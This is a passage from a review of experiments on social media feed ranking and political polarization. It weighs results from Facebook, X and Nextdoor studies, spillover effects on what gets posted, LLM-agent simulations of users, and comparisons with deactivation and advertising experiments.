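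The loss of survey respondents is a larger problem. The researchers collected 16,823 responses at signup, 5,700 just before the election and 3,739 just before the inauguration in January. They had planned for as many as 12,000 at the end. If the losses were even across rankers, the last survey covered only about 530 people per ranker. The results were similar when the researchers changed how long people had to keep the extension installed to be counted, which makes bias between the groups less likely. But people who keep research software installed for months may be unusually patient with an altered feed.

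The extension ran for about six months, but the rankers started at different times in September and early October, and the last survey of attitudes was in mid-January. The effect on polarization was therefore measured after three to four months. That is still far longer than the week in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, so it is less likely that such effects fade within days while the ranker is still running.

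Participants' phones showed the ordinary feeds throughout the experiment. The researchers recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so a participant could have seen the new ranking for as little as 30% of their time on social media. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform that applied the same ranking everywhere would reduce polarization more, partly because it would also affect what other people post and share. This is plausible but untested. If more exposure to Add News would strengthen its effect on polarization, it would probably also make people's experience worse.

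### Hiding political leaders

Another objective is to show users fewer posts by or about politicians. For *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) built a phone app called Twilly that participants used in place of X for 28 days. One version hid posts by political leaders, and another also hid posts that mentioned them. The filter worked on participants' phones, which avoids the main limit of a browser extension.

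Neither version reduced affective polarization. The study's *Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* report increases of 0.14 standard deviations (interval about −0.05 to +0.34) and 0.10 standard deviations (about −0.09 to +0.30), neither of them significant. These intervals make a large reduction unlikely, but they are compatible with one as small as the average that Stray and colleagues found.

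The researchers instead emphasize that people whose feeds hid political leaders became less likely to believe political rumours (by about 0.42 standard deviations) and less likely to be taken in by false combinations of headlines and images (by about 0.66). These effects are more than ten times as large as most effects in the other ranking experiments. Knowledge of the news also rose, but the gains became smaller or statistically uncertain after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

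The study's design gives strong reasons to doubt effects of that size. The abstract describes random assignment to three groups, but the supplement shows that recruitment happened in phases. In the first phase, the researchers assigned people either to the control group or to a treatment that this paper does not cover. In the second, they assigned new people to one of the two filters. Assignment was therefore random between the two filters, but not between the filters and the control group. Most of the control group had also finished before the election on 5 November, while many people with filters were still taking part.

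Jaidka and colleagues tested whether timing explained the results. They compared only people who started within three days of someone in another group, and separately adjusted for the week each person started. The effects on belief in misinformation remained. These checks make the election a less likely explanation, but they can't restore the random assignment, since people who joined early may have differed in ways nobody measured.

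A more serious concern is that the groups may have differed before the experiment began. In a table labeled as baseline in the supplement, the control group averaged 2.54 on the test with headlines and images, and the two filter groups averaged 3.06 and 3.03. If the label is correct, these gaps of about half a point were there before the filters were applied, and they are roughly as large as the effects the researchers estimate for the filters.

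Almost half the participants also dropped out, leaving 648 of the original 1,214. Dropout was similar in all three groups. The researchers had planned to continue until 1,200 people had completed the final survey, though that target covered four groups and the paper reports on three. They stopped early because more people dropped out than expected, about half of the volunteers were ineligible and the election was over. They say they decided to stop without looking at the results.

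Even if the effects are real, hiding politicians may not have caused them. The app did not replace the posts it hid, so participants with filters saw between a fifth and two-fifths fewer posts a day, but the political share of their feeds hardly changed. They may have believed fewer rumours because they saw less of X. They also liked and clicked on fewer posts, and people with the stricter filter stopped using the app somewhat sooner.

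Removing a different set of accounts did change how people felt about the other party. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments with 494 and 1,133 people. X users given an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers felt 23.5% better about the other party than the control group did, and the effect lasted at least six months. One possible reason for the different result is that influencers are more hostile than most politicians. Unfollowing also changes the accounts a feed draws from, so its effect can outlast the experiment. New follows may have had a similar lasting effect after people tried X's algorithm.

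### Whether the objective explains the earlier null results

The results so far fit two explanations for why the Meta experiments found nothing. The experiments may have had the wrong objective or, more simply, they may have changed too little hostile content. Facebook's chronological feed cut uncivil posts by 43%, but these made up only 3.2% of the feed, so the fall was about 1.4 percentage points. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the hostile share of the posts that participants saw fell by nearly 10 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the two studies define hostile content differently, but the difference is large.

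Stray and colleagues' experiment can't settle the matter, although it included Facebook. The researchers changed the feeds on all three platforms together and asked each person one set of questions about politics, so they can't tell which platform's feed affected the answers. The experiment also provides little evidence that one objective works better than another for polarization. The researchers could not distinguish the effect of the ranker that promoted bridging posts from that of the ranker that also demoted toxic ones, even though only the second had a significant effect compared with the control group. The rankers differed more clearly in their effects on behaviour. For example, Diverse Approval reduced time on X, while the estimates for the other four rankers were increases.

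A new objective doesn't guarantee an effect on attitudes either. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues demoted untrustworthy sources, as many critics of Facebook would have chosen to do, but polarization did not measurably change. This could be consistent with the results on X if people's feelings towards the other party respond to hostility and not to unreliability. Add News does not fit that explanation neatly, because it reduced polarization without selecting posts by hostility. It may have worked by crowding hostile posts out of the feed, or by showing people calmer coverage of the same events.

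## The case that ranking changes what gets posted, not only what gets read

All the experiments described so far changed what some people read. Most of the audience for people's posts still used the platform's ordinary ranker, so the people writing them had no new reason to write differently. According to the fourth interpretation of the evidence, ranking mainly affects what people choose to post, so these experiments missed its main effect.

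Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that an engagement ranker makes some kinds of post more visible than others, and that people who post notice which kinds spread and produce more of them. Clementson concludes that this changes the supply of posts for everyone, including people with a chronological feed, because their feeds also consist of posts written for an audience that mostly uses ranked feeds.

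If ranking changes what gets posted, an experiment on individuals compares two groups whose feeds draw on the same supply of posts. Even if everyone in Facebook's chronological-feed experiment had switched feeds, they would have been about 1 in 10,000 of the platform's US users, far too few to change what anyone posts. Clementson argues that mixed findings about short-term persuasion on Facebook and X are therefore compatible with serious risks to the information available to everyone.

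Törnberg (2026), in *Do We Need a Distributive Politics of Attention?*, extends the argument to politicians, journalists and political movements, who all compete for attention on these platforms. Threats, enemies and broken taboos attract attention most efficiently, so the competition favours people who use them, even if nobody tells them to. Törnberg argues that the large experiments on exposure "were not wrong, but they measured the wrong thing".

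### What an engagement ranker rewards

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people tend to engage more with a post the closer it gets to breaking the platform's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, cite this as evidence that posts just inside the rules get an outsized share of engagement.

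Outside researchers found something similar on Twitter. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

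| What participants reported | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 s.d. |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 s.d. |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 s.d. |
| Hostility towards the other side in political tweets | +0.24 s.d. |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side after a political tweet | −0.17 s.d. |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one, all tweets | +0.06 s.d. |
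| Wanting to see tweets like this one, political tweets | −0.18 s.d. |

Twitter's ranker favoured angry and partisan tweets, and it chose political tweets that readers wanted less. GPT-4's ratings of the tweets' content gave similar results. The earlier finding that the ranker promoted agitating accounts appears to come from the same data, so it is not independent confirmation.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on participants' stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and hostile, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common, so a platform that ranked this way might still reward people for attacking their audience's opponents. Such attacks became considerably less common when the researchers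 broke ties in favour of tweets without this hostility.

A later study linked the pattern on X to replies. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American users about their values in September and October 2024, and collected both of their feeds with a browser extension. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to reflect their values, but the ranker was more likely to promote posts that clashed with those values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but often replied to ones they disagreed with. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, but the study could not establish why.

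Replies made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions, but under X's August 2026 weights, a reply counts ten times as much as a like. If all the other interactions were likes, replies would supply about 42% of the total score under those weights. The weights in 2024 may have been different, and the study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted the diagnosis, writing on X that the software's predictions of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts meant to provoke anger and so attract attention. Bier said X had since given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows only a fourfold boost. Bier gave no data and did not say whether people saw less ragebait or wrote less of it. Clementson's second step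 would be supported only if they wrote less.

These studies show what rankers promoted, but not whether hostile posts themselves increase engagement. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A browser extension recorded two weeks of normal use, then hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid anything that about three in ten people would be expected to call toxic, which came to 7% of the posts, comments and replies in these users' browsers.

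Engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations on an index that included time spent, reactions, posts and clicks on advertisements. Participants spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A ranker trained to maximize engagement would therefore tend to promote toxic posts, even if its designers did not intend this.

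This kind of engagement does not mean that people enjoy what they see. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again.

Provoking anger can evidently help people who want an audience. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) used a classifier to find ragebait among Japanese posts on X, and found that it tended to spread faster than other posts and drew angrier replies. But people may share such posts quickly wherever they see them, so the finding does not show how much the ranker contributes to the faster spread.

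### How people who post respond

The evidence that ranking changes what people write is much weaker. The best-known example is Facebook's 2018 change to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", which gave more weight to comments and reshares. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, that European political parties had told Facebook the change pushed them towards negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

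The parties' account is direct testimony about why they changed what they posted, which no experiment on readers can provide. But parties have an interest in blaming Facebook for negative campaigning, and without a comparison group, we can't tell whether their posts would have become more negative anyway as elections approached.

Ordinary users also seem to learn from rewards. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, review evidence that people quickly learn which posts get likes, and that sharing attention-grabbing posts, including inaccurate ones, can become a habit. They report that feedback based on trust can reduce misinformation while keeping users engaged, which supports the idea that changing the reward changes behaviour. But likes come from other people, and the ranker affects them only indirectly, by deciding how many people see a post.

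Penalties have a clearer effect when people know about them. Grüning and Katsaros describe an earlier study of Facebook by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, which used the scores Facebook's software gave to comments that might break its rules. When Facebook removed a comment and told its author, the author became less likely to post similar comments. When Facebook hid the comment without telling anyone, the researchers found no significant effect. Rankers also usually demote posts without telling anyone, so authors have to infer the penalty from a lack of likes and replies. A professional who checks audience figures every day is more likely to notice than someone who comments occasionally.

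People may also write differently because of what they have just read, even if the rewards for posting stay the same. In the toxic-content experiment, hiding toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the average toxicity of the posts and comments they wrote by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This may be partly because people can't reply in kind to insults they never see. The experiment is good evidence that changing what people read can change what they post, but it doesn't test whether people learn from what a ranker rewards, because their own audiences stayed the same.

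Two much larger trials, each with 100,000 users, found no such effect on Nextdoor, a network that neighbours join with their real names and addresses. In 2022 Grüning and Katsaros tested a filter that hid offensive comments only after another user had reported them, which cut views of such comments by 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Users did not visit more, post more or write less offensive material in either trial.

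The two sets of results may not conflict, because the Nextdoor filters had little to remove. In the first trial, comments that users had reported as offensive made up less than 1% of the comments people saw. People also rarely wrote offensive posts, averaging about 0.002 per person per month, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect changes as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For this outcome, that is roughly 60% of the average, so they could easily have missed a fall of 25% or 30%. Nextdoor's users may also behave better than people on Twitter because their neighbours know who they are.

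None of these studies randomly varied how widely a ranker distributed an author's hostile posts and then checked what the author wrote next. Such an experiment would test the second step directly. Without one, the claim rests on evidence that people learn from likes, on the parties' testimony and on the plausible assumption that people who depend on an audience try to keep it.

### Whether creators influence their audiences

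A change in what gets posted matters politically only if the posts affect the people who see them. Some evidence comes from *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment on creators, people who build a following by posting original material online. The researchers recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube during the 2024 US election campaign. They encouraged some participants to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December. Some of these creators posted mostly about politics, while others posted mostly about subjects such as food or fashion and only occasionally mentioned policy. A comparison group followed creators who avoided politics almost entirely.

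The strongest encouragement was a quiz every two weeks that offered $20 for correct answers about the creators' nonpolitical content. People offered the quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator over the period. Compared with people who followed nonpolitical creators, their policy views moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the share of their donations going to liberal causes was around 10 percentage points higher. The mostly apolitical creators had about as much effect as the political ones despite making far fewer political videos, possibly because participants trusted them more.

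Part of the difference arose because the comparison group became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suggest that the quizzes led these people to spend more time on social media at a time when right-leaning content was unusually prominent. If so, the general supply of posts affected their views even though their assigned creators didn't discuss politics. But this is their interpretation of an unexpected result, and they did not vary the supply.

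The experiment by Chmel and colleagues makes the argument about supply more plausible, because it shows that a few creators can shift opinion within months. If a ranker led many creators to change what they posted, their audiences' opinions might change too. But the researchers chose the creators and paid people to watch them, so the results do not show that ranking affects what creators make.

### Why comparing individuals can miss the effect

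The standard analysis of an experiment assumes that there are no spillovers, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. If the treated group's feeds change what the control group sees, or if both groups depend on posts that a ranker has already influenced, the difference between the groups is not the effect of changing the whole system.

In an invented network with a million users, 20% of new posts are hostile when everyone has a ranked feed, because hostile posts get more attention there. If everyone had a chronological feed, people would have less reason to write such posts, and the share would fall to 10%. If some people used each feed, the share would fall between 10% and 20%, depending on how many used each. For simplicity, the example has both feeds show hostile posts in proportion to their share of new posts, and each percentage point of hostile posts makes readers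 0.2 degrees colder towards the other party.

| Feeds in use | Hostile share of new posts | Coldness caused, ranked users | Coldness caused, chronological users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranked | 20% | 4.00 degrees | |
| 1% chronological | 19.9% | 3.98 degrees | 3.98 degrees |
| Everyone chronological | 10% | | 2.00 degrees |

An experiment that moves 10,000 people, 1% of the network, to a chronological feed compares the two figures in the middle row. The difference between them is exactly zero, and a larger sample would only make the estimate more precise. But moving everyone to a chronological feed would make the average user 2 degrees warmer, about the same as the effect Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down the feed.

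The total effect of changing everyone's feed has two parts. Write Y(own feed, others' feeds) for a person's attitude, with R for ranked and C for chronological. Then

Y(C, C) − Y(R, R) = [Y(C, R) − Y(R, R)] + [Y(C, C) − Y(C, R)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else keeps the ranked one, which is roughly what the experiments on Facebook and X measured. The second bracket is the effect of then changing everyone else's feed. In the example, the first effect is zero and the second is the full 2 degrees. An experiment on individuals does not estimate the second effect, however large its sample.

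The toxic-content experiment allows a rough guess at how lower toxicity might spread from user to user. Cutting the toxicity of what people saw by 73% cut the toxicity of what they wrote by 25% to 30%, or 0.34% to 0.41% for each 1% fall in exposure. If everyone responded like this, a platform that cut exposure by 10% would also make new posts less toxic, which would cut exposure further, and so on, for a total fall of about 15% to 17%. This assumes that small changes have proportional effects and that other users would react like volunteers with a browser extension. If the null results from Nextdoor apply instead, exposure would fall by only the original 10%.

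Spillovers also depend on how a platform chooses posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports an experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which some users got random posts in place of ranked ones. Over a month, those users spent 35% less time on the platform and shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Recommendations on this platform depend very little on social networks, so the fall in sharing had no detectable effect on the control group, which makes the comparison more reliable. But most of the video creators' audience still used ranked feeds, so the experiment does not show what creators would make if every feed were random.

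### Why the effect could go either way

A sceptic can accept that spillovers exist and still reject the conclusion that ranking does serious harm. No study discussed here measures how ranking affects a whole platform's supply of posts, and both the size and the direction of that effect are uncertain. If the invented network's hostile share rose to 25% without ranking, switching everyone to a chronological feed would make the average user 1 degree colder, and the experiment on individuals would still find no difference.

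Such a rise is possible because a ranker can discourage posts by showing them to fewer people. Facebook's standard feed contained less material from untrustworthy sources than its chronological one, though emergency measures may explain part of the gap. If Facebook switched everyone to a chronological feed, those sources would gain readers and might post more. A chronological feed also rewards people for posting often, which could fill feeds with repetitive posts even if hostility fell.

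Writers would also adapt to any new ranker. If a platform adopted the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, writers might post more considerately. They might also learn which phrases a language model rates as compassionate and add them to posts that still attack people. The experiment could not detect either response, because almost none of the people who wrote the posts were in it.

Theory offers some support for the pessimistic view. In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio model a feedback loop in which users' behaviour affects how visible posts are, and visibility in turn affects behaviour. In the model, giving more weight to likes and shares amplifies misinformation and polarization. But this result depends on assumptions about how users behave, and real users may behave differently.

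Toxic posts also existed long before engagement ranking. Grüning and Katsaros cite a study by Avalle and colleagues of eight platforms over 34 years, which found that some patterns of toxic conversation persisted across very different designs. This suggests that people account for a large part of the problem. Ranking could still make the problem worse, but hostile posts on a ranked platform are not in themselves evidence that the ranker caused them.

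If ranking has badly damaged the supply of information on social media, we might expect heavier users to become worse at telling true claims from false ones. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, looked for this in two large panel studies, one about the 2020 election and the other about the COVID-19 pandemic. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in that ability. This counts against a large effect on heavy users' beliefs. But the studies compared individuals, so they could miss harm that reaches everyone, for instance if journalists and politicians behave differently on television because of what succeeds online.

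This last possibility makes the argument hard to test, because its supporters can attribute any null result to an effect that reaches both groups equally. To be testable, the argument has to predict something researchers can observe. For example, it could predict that when a platform gives replies more weight, the hostile share of new posts will rise more there than on similar platforms that didn't make the change.

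### Simulated platforms

Researchers can rarely change the ranking for an entire platform, but they can simulate a platform with language models acting as users. Li, Wertz and colleagues (*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, 2026) created 15,000 such agents and analysed the 13,835 that took at least one action. Each was a copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned an age, a gender, a level of education and an invented name. At each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets and chose which to like, comment on or repost, and which authors to follow.

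The researchers wanted to know how to get people to engage with reliable news. In the unmodified feed, news accounted for 1.1% of the agents' actions. That share rose to 7.6% when the researchers added two news posts to each feed, and to 12.0% when they added four. It was 15.0% when two news posts appeared to come from celebrities, and 40.8% when the two posts kept their real sources but were placed first and third in the feed.

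Li and colleagues checked the simulation against a human field experiment by Yu and colleagues that also increased the amount of news in people's feeds. The effects went in the same direction, and the gain in engagement for each percentage point of added news was similar. This is encouraging, but the human study measured how much news people watched, while the simulation counted likes and other actions. The check also covers only the versions that added news at random positions, so the largest result, from moving news to the top, has no human benchmark in the study. People seem unlikely to devote two-fifths of their activity to two news posts out of 40, so the agents may be far more sensitive to position than people are.

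A more basic limit is that the simulation could not test whether ranking changes what gets posted. The agents could comment but not write their own posts, and every feed was a random selection from a fixed pool of 467,312 tweets, apart from the researchers' changes. Like the experiments on human readers, the study compared ways of showing existing posts.

A simulation could let its agents write posts and see how many likes each post got, but the result would depend on whether the agents learned from likes as people do. Li and colleagues note that such agents can vary less than people and that their results can change from one run to the next. They recommend using simulations to choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests. To validate a simulation of creators, researchers would need data on how real creators respond when a platform changes the reach of their posts, and the parties'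 accounts of Facebook's 2018 change are too imprecise for that.

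## How large the measured effects are and whether they matter

Researchers who accept the same results disagree about whether the effects are large. Most experiments found either no change in how people feel about the parties or a change of one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale. A change that small is hardly noticeable in one person, but across a whole country it would equal a few years of the long rise in partisan hostility.

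### The results side by side

The table covers the main experiments that changed people's feeds on live platforms and measured their political attitudes. "None" means the researchers detected no change. A dash means the outcome was not among the study's main results.

| Experiment | Platform | What changed | Length | People | Feelings about the parties | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
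| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological feed | 3 months | About 23,000 and 21,000 | None | None |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook | No reshares | 3 months | About 23,000 | None | None |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | 3 months | 23,377 | None | None |
| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | 70% less from untrustworthy sources | 3 months | Over 15,000 | None | None on belief in false claims |
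| Levy | Facebook | Offers of opposing rather than agreeable news outlets | 2 months | 17,635 | Gap 0.58 degrees smaller | None |
| Bail and colleagues | Twitter | Opposing views added | 1 month | 1,652 | – | Republicans 0.11 s.d. more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 1,206 | None | 0.12 s.d. more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | 3,759 | None | None |
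| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | 727 | 2.11 degrees warmer to the other party | – |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts added | 7 days | 529 | 2.48 degrees colder to the other party | – |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five new rankers | 3 to 4 months | 9,386 | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | – |
| Jaidka and colleagues | X | Political leaders hidden | 28 days | 648 | None | – |

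Levy's experiment reduced hostility by about 1 degree, Stray and colleagues' by 1.5 and Piccardi and colleagues' by 2. Stray and colleagues suggest that the similar sizes of these effects may mean this research is producing replicable results.

The three figures measure different things, however. Levy's 0.96 degrees is how much the gap narrowed among people who subscribed to the outlets, and the 0.58 for everyone who received the offer is more comparable with the other two. The 1.5 degrees also measures the gap, but the 2.11 measures only warmth towards the other party. The experiments' only common finding is a small effect in the hoped-for direction.

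### Small for one person

A reduction of 1.5 degrees would narrow a gap of 56 degrees between the parties to 54.5. On Stray and colleagues' index, which also covers willingness to have friends in the other party, the average effect was 0.027 standard deviations. If someone picked one person at random from the groups with new rankers and one from the control group, the person with the new ranker would be less polarized about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 if the rankers did nothing.

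A small average change can come from larger changes in a few people. If one person in ten narrowed the gap by 15 degrees and nobody else changed, the average gap would also fall by 1.5 degrees. Researchers who have looked for especially responsive groups have mostly not found them, but most of these studies are too small to detect differences between groups unless they are large.

### Larger against the national trend

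The case for taking such effects seriously compares them with how fast polarization has grown. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combined 149 surveys from twelve countries. In 1978 the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other one, and by 2020 the gap had reached 56.3. A straight line through the US surveys rises by 0.56 points a year. Stray and colleagues round this to 0.6 and divide:

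1.5 ÷ 0.6 = 2.5 years.

On this measure, the new rankers reversed about two and a half years of rising polarization. The confidence interval for the trend runs from 0.37 to 0.75 points a year, so the effect could equal anywhere from two to four years of the trend even if the 1.5 estimate is exactly right. Piccardi and colleagues' result needs a different comparison because it concerns only feelings towards the other party. Americans' warmth towards other parties fell by 0.62 points a year, so 2.11 degrees equals about 3.4 years of that decline.

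The answer also depends on which of Stray and colleagues' two measures is used. In standard deviations, the US trend is about 0.021 a year. Dividing 0.027 by 0.021 gives 1.3 years, about half the published figure. The difference is apparently because the thermometer gap moved more than the question about friends did, or because the participants differed from one another more than Americans did in 1978, so the same change in degrees equals fewer standard deviations. The index was the preregistered outcome, so 1.3 years is arguably the better estimate, with statistical uncertainty ranging from less than half a year to about two and a half years.

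Both versions assume the effect lasts. Stray and colleagues measured a difference between groups while the rankers were running, not a change in how fast polarization grows. The table shows how much the gap would grow or shrink from its starting point if the national trend continued at 0.6 degrees a year and everyone got the new ranking.

| Effect of the new ranking | After 1 year | After 10 years |
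|---|---|---|
| No effect | +0.6 | +6.0 |
| 1.5 degrees, then wears off within months | +0.6 | +6.0 |
| 1.5 degrees for as long as the ranking runs | −0.9 | +4.5 |
| Another 1.5 degrees every year | −0.9 | −9.0 |

"Two and a half years" describes the third row, where polarization would drop once and then resume its rise, reaching each level two and a half years later than it otherwise would have. The experiment is compatible with that row but was too short to distinguish it from the other two rows where ranking has an effect.

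The calculation also extends to the whole country a result from volunteers who used social media on a computer. If only half of partisans used these platforms, and the rest were unaffected, the national gap would narrow by 0.75 degrees, or a little over a year of the trend. But a platform-wide change could have a larger effect than the experiment did, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

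### Leaving the platform altogether

The effect of removing the feed is a useful benchmark for the effects of changing it. In another part of the Meta project, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The control group got $25 to deactivate for only the first week, so the comparison covers the remaining five weeks. In those weeks, 15% to 20% of the deactivation group used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90% of the control group.

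Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarization by 0.031 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062. Leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030, with an interval that includes zero. Neither result was significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Leaving either platform did not detectably change issue polarization, and the intervals exclude effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

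These estimates are for people who gave up the platform completely. The average effect across everyone assigned to leave Facebook would be about 0.026, almost the same as Stray and colleagues' 0.027. The two indexes contain different questions and both estimates are imprecise, but a new ranking seems to reduce polarization by roughly as much as quitting Facebook does.

Ranking could still have larger effects than quitting. People who leave also lose the news and the friendly posts from supporters of the other party, while a ranker can keep those and demote the insults. In the 2020 experiment, people who left Facebook became 0.098 standard deviations worse at recognizing recent news events. They also moved about 8 minutes a day to other social apps, where they presumably saw some of the same political material.

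An earlier experiment by some of the same economists found larger effects. Before the 2018 midterm elections, they paid Facebook users to leave for a month. The experiment began with 2,897 participants. Issue polarization fell by 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarization by 0.06, though the second change was not statistically significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that Facebook made less difference in 2020 because a presidential campaign reaches people through many other sources, or that the results differ because the surveys asked about different issues. The 2018 study was also much smaller, so its estimates are less reliable.

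Small average effects could still matter in an election. In 2020, leaving Facebook appeared to lower Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 percentage points among the participants, enough to decide a close state. This result narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. It also looks too large, since people who left Facebook barely changed their opinion of Trump. Based on the relationship between opinions of Trump and votes in the control group, that change would predict a shift in votes less than a third as big.

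### Political advertising and one-off treatments

Campaigns pay to put political messages in feeds, so removing those messages is another test of how much feeds affect voters. In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, they replaced all political advertisements with nonpolitical ones for a random part of this sample. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week, though half saw about 9 or fewer.

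Removing the advertisements had no detectable effect on knowledge, turnout, opinions of the candidates or either kind of polarization. For polarization, the confidence intervals exclude effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations, or about two years of the national trend. The result is less surprising because campaigns mostly showed the advertisements to their own supporters, and 46% of the presidential ones were meant to raise donations, while only 26% were meant to persuade.

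An effect can be worth paying for even if it is too small to detect in an experiment with more than 60,000 people. The Cato Institute reports in a research brief on the study that $1,000 of additional advertising brought at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Earlier research estimated that television advertising brought about 6 votes per $1,000. Online advertisements could therefore have been as cost-effective as television without having a measurable effect on the average voter.

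Effects are larger in experiments that try to reduce hostility directly, for example by correcting false beliefs about the other party or arranging conversations with its supporters. Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, reviewed 77 such treatments from 25 studies. The average gain was 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, more than twice the effect of moving hostile posts down on X, but it faded within two weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), three-quarters of the gain had disappeared after one week, which would leave about 1.4 points.

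A feed that keeps producing an effect of 1.5 degrees would therefore have a larger effect than the average one-off treatment after about a week. Stray and colleagues make a version of this argument to defend their smaller result. A platform can apply a ranking to every user and leave it running, whereas somebody has to repeat each conversation or correction.

Holliday and colleagues also tested combining several treatments, in an experiment with 3,500 people, and repeating treatments, in one with more than 5,000. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting effects. They conclude that lasting change requires different behaviour from politicians and different incentives, not more treatments aimed at individuals. Reranking also reaches people one at a time, so this criticism may apply to it. Stray and colleagues count it as a structural change because it also alters the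 rewards for politicians and journalists, but their experiment measured only its effect on readers.

### Whether weeks can stand in for years

The longest experiments in the table lasted three to four months, while many participants had used social media for a decade or more. A null result over weeks is good evidence against a quick effect but provides little evidence about a slow one.

If Facebook had caused the entire rise in American affective polarization at a steady rate of 0.021 standard deviations a year, five weeks off Facebook would prevent an increase of only 0.002 standard deviations. To have a good chance of detecting that, researchers would need nearly four million people in each group, or about 1.4 million if they could adjust for earlier answers that correlated with the later ones at 0.8. The deactivation experiment's margin of error was about 15 times larger than this effect.

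By the same arithmetic, the effect the researchers did estimate probably doesn't keep growing. If every five weeks on Facebook added 0.031 standard deviations, a year would add 0.32. That is 15 times the national trend, which includes the effect of everything that polarizes Americans. Either the effect levels off soon or the true figure is much smaller than 0.031.

Stray and colleagues argue that their result is probably close to its long-run level, because industry experience suggests that users take about three months to adjust to a change in an algorithm. That experience is a reasonable guide to how people use a platform, but their attitudes could take longer to settle.

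Research on repeated messages gives some reason to doubt that small effects add up indefinitely. In *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, 2,588 people saw either one or three persuasive messages about climate change, and the researchers followed them for up to ten weeks. Repetition made the persuasion last longer, but only in the short term. But three messages are a poor approximation of years of reading a feed. Effects may also last longer when people permanently change whose messages they see. X users who unfollowed partisan influencers still felt warmer towards the other party six months later.

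Evidence from longer periods is less direct. Nyhan and colleagues' comparison of recent and long-standing Facebook users is of limited help because early joiners may differ from late ones. Boxell and colleagues' US data start in 1978, long before social media, and polarization was already rising then. Across their twelve countries, polarization did not rise faster where more people had begun to get news online. But it trended upward after 2000 in ten of the twelve, so the comparison does not rule out that the internet contributed. The comparison is strongest as evidence against social media being the main cause.

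### Whether opinions change more easily than party feelings

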